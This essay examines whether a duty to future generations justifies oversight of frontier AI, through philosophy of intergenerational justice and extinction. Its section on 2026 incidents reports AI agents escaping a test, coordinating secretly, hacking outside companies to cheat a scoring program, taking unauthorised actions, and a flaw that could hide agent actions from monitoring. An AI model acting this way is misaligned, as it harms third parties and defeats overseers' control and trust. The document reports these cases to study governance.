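# Can a duty to future generations justify precautionary oversight of frontier AI?

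## What is the argument, and what would it ask of AI developers?

Precautionary oversight of frontier AI is government control over the development of the most capable AI systems before anyone has proved that those systems will cause harm. Some supporters justify it by a duty to future generations. They argue that a bad enough outcome would damage or end the lives of people not yet born, who cannot vote, sue or object. The argument involves two disputes, a long one in moral philosophy about what the living owe to those who come after them and one in regulation about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

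Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. An agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out a task of many steps with little human help. The governance researcher Markus Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek helped write the July 2023 white paper that introduced the term. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) explain that the term referred to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology does. Laws need a more definite boundary. Early rules used the amount of computation that goes into training a model, and President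 Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anderljung and Korinek concede that computation is a rough measure of capability, which is itself a rough measure of risk.

Future generations are people who are not yet born, not children alive today. Talk of "our children and grandchildren" blurs this distinction. A six-year-old has rights now, even if the harm reaches her in 2080, but someone who will be born in 2080 has no such standing yet. It is a philosophical question whether anyone can owe that person anything.

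Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur, and the principle has stronger and weaker versions. The harm that matters most here is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen without any deaths, for example under a regime that no later generation could remove, a situation usually called lock-in. This argument separates existential risks from catastrophic ones, which the World Internet Conference puts in the same category. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of its members, and people born two centuries later might live much as they would have without it. The conference also admits that the conditions that could trigger the worst outcomes are poorly understood, whereas crime, false information and failures of critical systems have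 already done damage.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never meant to release, running with reduced safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. Other developers then found incidents of their own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces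 delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and found three organisations that its Claude models had hacked, that Meta's Muse had hacked one company, and that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its three cases to a misconfigured test environment and describes a separate British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

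OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned run. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on October 1. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further on November 30, delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six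 weeks, from November to January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

These incidents are only indirect evidence about risks to future generations. They harmed people alive now, who work for or use the services of the organisations that the agents entered, and those organisations can change their passwords and rebuild their servers. The incidents bear on the narrower question of whether developers can keep control of their agents and notice when they are losing it, and the record on that is poor. An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the board. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had not switched that monitoring on for these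 tests.

It takes many steps of inference to get from this episode to extinction or lock-in. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks, and the agents attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring program worked. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product safeguards can reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Still, OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and thinks loss of control is possible with its current models.

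### A ladder of oversight

In each of those pauses, the developer chose when to stop and when to start again, so none of them was oversight, which is outside power over developers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described good pacing as developers taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they must. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, adds that the public has no assurance that they will take that time. Outside power comes in degrees, like the rungs of a ladder.

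Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. A developer must tell a public body what it is training, what its tests have found and what has gone wrong. Anderljung and Korinek would add a register of models and protection for whistleblowers. If the law had required reports of agents reaching the internet without permission, a regulator might have heard about OpenAI's problem in May or June, but with only that power it could not have made OpenAI act.

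Outside audit comes next, with independent experts examining the models and the developer's safety practices. Anderljung and Korinek want them to search for flaws rather than run a fixed list of tests. METR's work at OpenAI shows how much an audit depends on who controls its terms. The three investigators had six days on the premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published, though METR reports that any removal important to its conclusions was marked. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a company might not invite investigators back, but says it stands by its findings. The Decoder reports that a full inquiry of the kind METR has called for could take weeks or months. In October METR and Redwood announced that an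 earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, and an auditor without legal powers cannot force a developer to let it check.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may not go ahead until the regulator agrees. Under the first two kinds of oversight, it may go ahead unless someone finds a reason to object. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggest a "safety case", a documented argument by the developer that its system poses no unacceptable risk, which the regulator then probes. They compare this with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies. A licence required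 only for release would not have applied to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. The licence would have had to cover training or testing.

The strongest measures are orders to stop. In early 2024, Anderljung and Korinek could not say what the United States government could do if it learned that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Some emergency and consumer-protection powers might have applied, but Congress had not designed any of them for this purpose.

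The distinction between these measures matters because some impose much heavier burdens than others. Disclosure takes staff time and may expose some trade secrets. An order to stop can make a company lose its lead, and it can also delay benefits for everyone else, such as a medicine that researchers find a year later than they might have. Someone who thinks that the living owe future generations only a little could well accept a duty to report but reject a power to halt. A regulator also needs the weaker measures to use the stronger ones well, because without disclosures or audits it would be guessing when it ordered a developer to stop.

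### Five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. People who are not yet born can be owed something.
2. Frontier AI could affect them gravely and irreversibly.
3. Where a possible harm is grave and irreversible, it can be right to act before there is proof.
4. Public authority may enforce that precaution against people alive today.
5. Legislatures and courts can keep that authority within limits.

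Each step can fail on its own. The first fails if nobody can wrong a person who does not exist, particularly when the choice also changes who will exist. The second fails if people can repair the damage AI does. A critic could object to the third that delay also harms people, so caution gives no clear direction. The fourth fails if the duty is real but purely moral, like a duty of gratitude, and so not something a state may enforce. And someone who accepts the first four steps may still expect officials to abuse the power, companies to capture it, or a temporary measure to become permanent.

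The argument needs all five steps, so it is weaker than any one of them. A reader who gave each step an 80 per cent chance of being right, and treated those chances as independent, would give the whole argument about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Oversight could still be justified if the argument fails, because people alive today have an interest in not being harmed by AI, and a government might oversee developers for their sake even if the first step is wrong.

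The first two steps determine how much is at stake and for whom, and the third determines when to act. How far up the ladder a government may go depends heavily on the last two steps, and the incidents of 2026 provide very little evidence about either.

### The six-month hold

One power near the top of the ladder would let a regulator delay a model's training for six months once the model meets a trigger, a condition that the law states in advance. The trigger might be a measured ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The regulator would not have to show that the model will harm anyone. The order would lapse after six months, and the legislature would have to decide whether the regulator could issue another.

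During the hold, the developer's expensive computers would sit idle or do other work, and its engineers would move to other jobs. Anthropic's delay gives some idea of how a developer could use the time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using its six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security projects and to protect its models better against theft. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That figure comes from the company itself and gives little indication of how many of the vulnerabilities were dangerous.

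Six months is more than four times as long as Anthropic's delay. Amodei called even six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, a six-month hold could make a single American company lose its place among its rivals, and a hold on all of them could use up at least half of the national lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". But he would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, which is close to a hold with no fixed length. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international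 agreement, so by his account six months would be far too short.

The trigger for a delay may be harder to get right than its length. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, but a threshold works only if testers can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as its models later showed. Anderljung and Korinek note that researchers had wide access to OpenAI's GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered that it reasoned better when asked to think step by step. A regulator could allow for such surprises by setting the trigger low, but this would delay some models that were never dangerous, and the wait for their benefits would fall entirely on people alive today.

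## Can people who do not yet exist be owed anything?

Wilfred Beckerman, an economist, and Joanna Pasek, a philosopher, deny that unborn people can have rights. They argue, partly from grammar, that only someone who exists can have something, whether a bicycle or a right, and future people do not exist. Mises Review quotes Beckerman's remark that the unborn "cannot have two legs or long hair or a taste for Mozart".

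The argument has some odd implications. Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, discusses Beckerman and Pasek's example of a person who sets a bomb to go off in two hundred years. Beckerman and Pasek agree that the explosion would harm many people, but they think the bomber violated nobody's rights because none of those people existed when he planted it. Similarly, they argue that nobody can have a right to oil that an earlier generation has burned, just as a child cannot have a right to a toy that another child has just destroyed.

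Beckerman and Pasek accept that the living have an obligation to take future people's interests into account, but they regard it as a matter of humanity, not justice. A right can override what is profitable or convenient for the living, whereas a humanitarian concern is only one consideration among others. Their view therefore supports milder forms of oversight better than the strictest ones.

Another objection comes from theories on which justice consists of terms that people accept because they cooperate and can help or hurt one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains why such terms are hard to extend to distant generations. Someone born in 2200 can neither offer anything to people alive now nor retaliate against them, and this imbalance of power is permanent. Some philosophers add that having a right means controlling what another person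 owes, by being able to demand or waive it, and that future people have no such control over the living.

That theory of rights does not easily account for infants, who cannot demand or waive anything either. Its main rival holds that a right protects a person's interests whether or not she can enforce it, so it covers infants and can cover the unborn. Reciprocity can also be indirect, as when a generation that received schools and courts from its parents provides them for its children. Generations also overlap, so someone born in 2035 will be able to vote and sue while many of today's AI developers and ministers are still alive. The bargaining objection is therefore weakest for harms that arrive within a few decades.

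### The non-identity problem

Even if the unborn can hold rights, a harder puzzle arises when our choices affect who is born. Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* begins with a case that avoids this puzzle. A lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. His laziness did not affect who was born, so the same people would have lived and escaped the leak if he had done his job. He therefore made things worse for them, and the two-century delay does not excuse him.

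Parfit then imagines a community that must either deplete its resources or conserve them. If it chooses Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries and may be much lower after that, though life will still be well worth living. Parfit argues that the people who come later would have no complaint, because the choice also changes who they are. If a woman conceives a month earlier or later, a different egg and sperm produce a different child. Policies that change daily life also change whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. The effect spreads, so after two centuries plausibly nobody alive would have been born under the other policy.

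The puzzle arises for anyone who holds a person-affecting view, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. In its usual, comparative form the reasoning goes like this:

1. A policy wrongs a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. Without Depletion, the people who live with the shortages would never have existed.
3. Their lives are worth living, so Depletion does not leave them worse off.
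4. Depletion therefore wrongs none of them.

AI policy would change who is born too, perhaps faster. Suppose that a regulator has to decide whether to impose a six-month hold. Depending on its decision, new models reach workplaces at different times, different people lose their jobs or move to another city, and they meet different partners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission estimate that the Erasmus student exchange may have produced more than a million babies, and a technology that reorganised whole economies would presumably have a larger effect than a student exchange. Now suppose that the regulator does nothing, and that by 2200 people live under a regime that used AI to make itself permanent. A woman living there is poorer and less free than people might have been, but she is glad to be alive. She cannot say that a hold would have improved her life,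 because if the regulator had acted she would not have been born. (Extinction raises a separate question, since it would leave no later people to complain.)

Philosophers disagree about how widely this problem applies. Jörg Tremmel argues in *The scope of the non-identity problem* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2019) that a single policy often has an insignificant influence on who is born, given the concepts of causation that lawyers and scientists use. Jonas Harney thinks that virtually any small act may affect who lives in the distant future, and Thomas Bontly finds that climate policy has a highly significant effect on who is born. Tremmel's point seems stronger for one company's decision to patch a server than for a change in how millions of people work. In either case, the problem does not excuse harm to people who are already alive or whose parents would have conceived them at the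 same moment anyway.

### Rights that begin later

The simplest answer to Beckerman and Pasek is that future people will have rights once they exist, and the living can violate those rights by what they do now. Griffith says that planting the bomb is part of violating the rights of the people it later injures. He defends this with eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives much the same answer without it. Griffith also replies to the point about the burned oil, saying that whether people can fulfil a duty depends on what is possible when they act, and the living can still leave some oil in the ground.

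Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, thinks this answer is too lenient on reckless people. He imagines a generation that ignores climate change for trivial benefits, and a later generation that repairs the damage before it affects anyone in the distant future. If rights are violated only when somebody suffers, the careless generation was lucky and wronged nobody. The same would be true of a developer who trained a dangerous model with poor safeguards but happened to cause no harm. Floris wants to say that such recklessness wrongs future people at the time, even if they never suffer from it. A regulator probably doesn't need that conclusion and can rely on the developer's duty alone, which the developer broke even if no rights violation has yet occurred.

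Future rights do not solve the non-identity problem, which Griffith deliberately sets aside. They also do not settle how much future people may claim. The usual examples are welfare rights, such as a right to subsistence, and nobody has a right to be born, so this reply supports a claim to a basic minimum.

Rahul Kumar does address the non-identity problem. As Floris explains his view, what the living owe a person as a matter of respect does not depend on which particular person she turns out to be. In an example from Parfit, a man leaves a trap on his land that maims a five-year-old ten years later. The man would be equally at fault whichever child had walked there. For Kumar, the wrong lies mainly in conduct that fails to take proper account of other people's claims, and it is possible to wrong someone without harming her. The woman in 2200 can then complain that nobody considered people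 like her, even though a more careful decision would have led to someone else being born instead.

A critic could reply that the future person would gladly have waived her claim in exchange for her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a person can have a legitimate complaint about an act without wishing that it had never happened. Parfit shows why this is difficult with two cases. A drunk driver who causes you to lose a leg is still to blame if the injury later keeps you out of a war in which you would have died, but he could not have known that it would. A surgeon who scars your face to save your sight knows that the operation is not worse for you, and deserves no blame. Policymakers who understand the non-identity problem have the same kind of knowledge as the surgeon. Whether they are also blameless depends on whether being brought into existence is a benefit that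 can make up for a harm, as saved sight makes up for a scar, and Parfit does not settle that question.

On Kumar's account, people owe future generations proper consideration more than any particular result. Disclosure and audits fit this account well because they would show whether a developer had looked for dangers to later generations and had reasons for accepting them. The account is less useful to a regulator who wants to stop a developer that has searched carefully for such dangers, reported honestly and still disagrees.

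### A minimum or an equal share

On the ordinary test, a policy harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If she would not otherwise have existed, there is no alternative level of well-being to compare with her actual one. A threshold account of harm can still count her as a victim because it compares her well-being with a fixed standard instead. A policy harms her if it brings her into existence below that standard or puts her below it later. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the conditions that she would not be in that state if the people responsible had not affected her at all, and that they failed to keep any unavoidable harm to a minimum.

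On this test, the woman in 2200 can have a complaint only if T is high enough. Many versions set T at the level where people can meet their basic needs. Christoph Herrler, in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), argues for a minimum based on human rights, with adequate access to food, water and a safe environment. Such a test might permit depletion, because people could live much worse than others would have and still have enough. It might also permit a permanent dictatorship that fed and housed everyone, unless the minimum included political freedom. Critics of thresholds think any exact line will be arbitrary, and its position decides whether people in these cases have a complaint.

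The threshold test also misses some ordinary harms. A thief who steals a millionaire's new convertible leaves him far above any plausible minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore supports counting an act as harmful if it meets either the threshold test or the comparative one. This may favour the living, because a disastrous AI policy could harm an existing person on both tests, but could harm someone whose birth depended on the policy only on the threshold test.

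A minimum of this sort can support strong measures against a narrow class of outcomes. If a model might leave later generations without food or safety, the case for delaying it is no weaker because those people are not yet born. But the threshold account gives no reason to delay a model whose worst plausible result is a less prosperous twenty-third century.

Some egalitarians would set the standard higher, near the level that the living enjoy. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, recounts Beckerman's objection that if economic growth makes later generations richer, equal shares would mean conserving less for them. Anyone who expects AI to bring abundance could use the same reasoning against a hold. And if future people are compared only with one another, a future in which everyone was equally miserable would meet the standard of equality. Giving priority to the worst off avoids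 that result but can demand too much, because so many people may live in the future that a tiny gain for each of them could require large sacrifices now.

### Outcomes that are worse for nobody

Parfit looks for an objection that does not depend on anyone having been harmed. He compares two fourteen-year-old girls who each have a child and give the child a poor start in life. One could have waited and given a later child a better start. The other has an illness that will soon make her sterile, so her only alternative was to have no child. The two children are equally badly off, yet only the girl who could have waited seems open to criticism. The objection to her choice must therefore depend on a comparison with the child she might have had instead. Parfit generalizes this into the impersonal principle that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than the people who might have lived.

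Parfit tests his intuition on two medical programmes, each of which would let 1,000 more children a year be born without a certain handicap. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born healthy. The other advises women to delay conception for at least two months, so different children are born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. Someone who accepts both the threshold and the comparative test of harm might prefer the first programme, because only the children it would have treated could later say that cancelling it had made them worse off.

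Parfit admits that he has no adequate reply to those who reject his principle, and that it applies straightforwardly only when the same number of people would live either way. But a technology that changed whole economies would almost certainly change the birth rate. A principle that also covers cases where the numbers differ is hard to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that some impersonal theories lead directly to the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

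An impersonal theory that tells people to bring about the best outcome could justify any kind of oversight, including a halt of many years, but it could also forbid a six-month hold. Charlotte Unruh, writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review, describes a policy that would make life slightly worse for a few centuries and better after that. She argues that a community has a reason to choose it, even though the people who would have missed out on the improvement would then never exist. If a faster AI programme would leave later generations healthier, an impersonal theorist has to count that against delay, so supporters of oversight who appeal to the best outcome cannot assume that it favours caution.

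### Just institutions and inherited goods

The American political philosopher John Rawls approached this question by asking how much each generation should save for later ones. He imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society or which generation they belonged to. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he assumed that they would care about their descendants. He later dropped that assumption and required them to choose the rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed, which resulted in his just savings principle.

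The saving is meant to establish and preserve just institutions. Until those are secure, each generation must set aside what its successors need to reach them. After that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people must maintain the institutions and leave at least the equivalent of what they received. They have no duty of justice to make their successors ever richer.

Rawls never discussed the non-identity problem and mostly assumed that the number of future people was fixed, so his principle has to rely on a solution from elsewhere, perhaps from the threshold account. But his principle covers lock-in better than a list of basic needs does. A government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove would destroy just institutions even if it kept everyone fed. The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator whose emergency powers never lapsed. And because Rawls does not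 require endless growth, a hold that made people in 2200 slightly less rich would not wrong them, as long as they still inherited what his principle requires.

Another approach relies on duties to one another and to the dead, rather than to people who do not yet exist. On this view, the living owe respect to the valuable things their predecessors left and to the projects their contemporaries direct at the future. A researcher who begins a fifty-year study, for example, needs people in the future to finish it. The living must therefore not wilfully destroy inherited goods or the practices that make such projects possible. Future people benefit, but nobody has to identify them or explain how they can hold rights.

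The word "wilfully" makes the duty too narrow, because AI developers do not set out to destroy what earlier generations built. The duty would have to cover reckless gambles as well. Its defenders would also have to say which inheritances deserve protection, since people inherit bad institutions along with good ones. With those two changes, the duty could support stopping a project that threatened to wreck a society's courts or its science. It is again a minimal duty, requiring only that people refrain from destruction, and it would not justify preserving every custom that AI might change.

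### Unequal claims

Even if future people have claims, those claims may be weaker than those of the living. Floris argues that they are. He calls future people "expected persons", meaning persons with a sufficient probability of existing, and he thinks this gives them rights now. Just as the living can respect the wishes of the dead, they can respect the claims of people who do not exist yet. But he gives expected persons a lower status because he thinks something valuable only for the sake of another thing is less valuable than that thing. For example, an opportunity to educate poor children matters because educating them matters. Similarly, he argues, being an expected person matters only because being a person does. Once future people are born, their status will equal that of everyone else alive at the time.

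Future people's claims can outweigh those of the living despite their lower status, because the strength of a right also depends on how much is at stake. Floris says the living must limit the worst effects of climate change if the alternative is enjoying trivial benefits. But if the same resources could feed people who have long gone hungry, and the interests on both sides are equally weighty, the living come first. In the case of the six-month hold, his view would put protection from a lasting tyranny ahead of a company's lost profits. It is much less clear what his view would imply if a patient would die waiting for a medicine, particularly when the tyranny is only a possibility.

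The step from value to status is open to doubt. An opportunity to teach may be worth less than teaching because it may not lead to any teaching, but a future person who does come to exist will suffer as much as anyone. Parfit and Rawls both rejected the idea that people's well-being counts for less merely because it lies in the future. Floris says that his argument does not depend on when people live, since the lower status comes from being only an expected person. He leaves open whether that status rises with the probability of existing. If it does, AI that made human survival less likely would also weaken the claims of the people it threatened, which would be a strange result. He could avoid most of this problem by giving equal status to everyone whose probability of existing is above a set level, which he also allows.

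Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) approach this conflict from medical ethics and propose a multigenerational bioethics of AI risk. They warn that the strongest versions of longtermism, taken to an extreme, could permit people to neglect or even harm large numbers of the living for the sake of later generations. Anyone developing a multigenerational bioethics would have to decide what a living patient may lose for people not yet born. Floris's rule for equal stakes is one possible answer, and Parfit's indifference to who benefits suggests another.

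### Where the theories agree

A sceptic who thinks that only a person made worse off can have a complaint, and who accepts Parfit's argument that our choices affect who is born, may conclude that the living cannot wrong the people of 2200 as long as those people have lives worth living. None of the replies refutes this position. Her case for oversight would have to rest on people alive today and on those who would be born with or without the policy.

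Under the other theories, it is wrong to leave later generations without the means of a decent life when the living could prevent it with modest sacrifice. Beckerman and Pasek would call this a failure to act humanely, while a threshold theorist would call it a harm. Support for preserving just institutions is also broad but less complete. Rawls requires it directly, and the duty to protect inherited goods gives another reason for it. The theories disagree about whether the living also owe later generations equal shares or the best possible future.

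A government that wanted to rely on the common ground would aim its oversight at severe and lasting damage. It could impose a six-month hold only in response to a risk of such damage, and unease about how AI might change society would not be enough. The theories still differ over how much living people should sacrifice, but that hardly matters if a hold delays only profits. If it delays a treatment that dying patients need, and later people have no more at stake, Floris would put the patients first, whereas on Parfit's view it would not matter whether the people at risk had already been born.

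## If AI ended or controlled the human future, would future generations be wronged?

AI could do severe and lasting damage in at least three ways. Humanity might die out. It might survive but permanently lose the ability to govern itself, because an AI system, or a few people who control one, hold power that nobody can take away. Or people might stay free but live in a poorer and more dangerous world. In the last two cases, later people would live with the consequences. Extinction would leave no later people, so it is hard to say whom it would wrong apart from the people it killed. How likely these outcomes are is a separate dispute, and *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) offers only rough estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

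### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes risks by how the catastrophe would happen. A decisive risk is the possibility of a single abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example involves a superintelligence, an AI system much more intelligent than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It would kill people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it could use.

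An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions. A fault or an attack begins in one place and spreads to whatever depends on it, and some of the effects feed back and grow. Over the years this weakens democratic institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that society would once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the process with the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

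Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals hijack household devices, networks of such devices attack power grids, and people can no longer trust that a message from a friend is genuine. She also describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further.

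The scenario is a thought experiment, so it explains how the gradual route could work without showing that it is likely. The final collapse is the hardest part to establish. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. She doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie, so it would be difficult to tell a society close to collapse from one in temporary decline.

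A decisive event would affect later generations all at once, either by preventing them from existing or by setting the conditions they are born into. If the decline were gradual, several generations might live through it. Long before any collapse, someone born in 2060 would inherit less reliable elections and news than her parents did, and would find them harder to repair. It would be harder to say who had wronged her, because no single company's product would have caused the decline by itself. A six-month hold on a model with dangerous hacking skills might prevent or postpone a sudden disaster, but much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario could come from ordinary assistants and automated services that would never trigger such a hold.

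### Dying out and being extinct

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as people distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or die early. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of human beings afterwards would also be bad.

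On what Torres calls equivalence views, an AI that ended humanity would not wrong future generations. A superintelligence that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe because it would cause the most deaths, but the last deaths would be bad for the same reason as the first. On these views, if everybody freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened when the last person died of old age. On further-loss views, a world without people is itself a loss, perhaps a much greater one than the deaths. Torres recounts Parfit's comparison of peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far greater than the difference between the first two, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

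Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better, for example because it would contain no human suffering. Almost all of them reject killing anyone to bring it about, so they too have reason to oppose an AI system that would kill people.

Torres imagines several ways in which a superintelligence could end humanity. It might attack with drones or engineered pathogens while disabling food supplies and government, which would be terrible on nearly any view. It might persuade everyone that having children is wrong, so that the species dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, but would object to manipulation. Or it might kill everyone instantly and without warning. Whether an equivalence theorist thinks that would be bad depends on whether death can harm a person who never feels it.

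Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and is sceptical of predictions that AI will cause extinction, but still favours measures to prevent such catastrophes because of the suffering and death they would involve. People who knew that the world was ending might suffer more than the victims of other disasters, because they could not take comfort in what would survive them. Someone can therefore want strict oversight of AI while giving no weight to the generations that would never exist.

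Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* raises a difficulty for accounts that look only at deaths. If humanity survives, billions of people will still die, many of them painfully and before their time. Those deaths seem different because other people will live on afterwards. An equivalence theorist could answer that an attack would take decades of life from its victims, whereas later deaths are part of lives that may be well worth living. That explains why the killing would be so bad, but people who also regret the empty world afterwards will want a further reason.

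The date of extinction also affects who would be wronged. If AI killed everyone next year, nearly all the victims would be people alive today, whereas a gradual decline ending in extinction in 2150 would mostly kill people not yet born. Those people would have an ordinary complaint against whoever caused the final collapse, though the non-identity problem might weaken their complaint against people today. So extinction can wrong future generations by killing them. It is harder to say whether it also wrongs the people who would have been born after the last generation.

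### The lives that would never happen

The total view is the simplest basis for saying that it matters if future people never exist. On this view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years, assuming a stable population and lifespans of a hundred years. If most of their lives were good, preventing them would be an enormous loss on the total view. Some longtermists, who regard improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority, also count conscious digital people living in computer simulations and estimate that there could be as many as 10^58 future lives.

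On the total view, extinction would be extremely bad, but it does not follow that extinction wrongs the people who never exist. A utilitarian who accepts this view has a duty to bring about the better outcome, even if that duty is owed to no one in particular. The total view therefore supports strong oversight whether or not unborn people can be owed anything. But it also implies that we have a reason to create people if their lives would be good, which many people reject.

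The usual alternative is the asymmetry, the view that a couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child they know would live in constant agony, but do nothing wrong by not conceiving one they know would be happy. A common explanation is that the suffering child would exist to complain, whereas the happy child, never conceived, would not. The philosopher Jan Narveson reasoned similarly about the species and, Torres reports, concluded that people have no moral obligation to keep humanity going.

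Under the asymmetry, miserable future lives count against continuing the species and happy ones count for nothing. Since some future lives will presumably be miserable, a painless extinction would seem like an improvement. Defenders of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives offset miserable ones without creating a reason to have more happy lives, but they then have to explain why happiness has the first effect and not the second.

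Johann Frick, who defends the asymmetry, argues that a person's well-being gives others reasons only if she exists. He objects to treating people as interchangeable containers for happiness. *Against Conditional Beneficence* replies that even a utilitarian can value each individual for her own sake, so Frick's objection does not by itself show that there is no reason to create happy people. This seems right, since someone can regret that a particular kind of life will never happen without thinking that any other life would do just as well. But the reply shows only that the possible happiness of a person who never exists might still matter, not that she has a complaint.

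*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) also discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection to the idea that adding people is morally neutral. Suppose a disaster harms living people and also leads to more births. If the larger population is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, the overall change may also count as neither better nor worse, even though the harm was plainly bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out other values. The objection matters for AI policy because AI would probably change the birth rate too.

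### What extinction would do to the living

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns avoids these puzzles by asking who could object to extinction. She uses the contractualism of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She argues that only people who are alive can object, because those who would have been born later never exist. The living could object that extinction might kill them, hurt them or fill their last years with dread. As Torres quotes her, if a principle that permitted extinction had "no involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests", nobody could reasonably reject it.

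Finneron-Burns's conclusion depends on both contractualism and the premise that nobody can have a claim to be brought into existence. If existence can benefit a person, as Parfit thought possible, a critic might argue that people who would miss out on it have at least some claim to it. The critic would then have to explain why childless couples do not wrong their possible children, perhaps by saying that a couple's own reasons easily outweigh such a claim.

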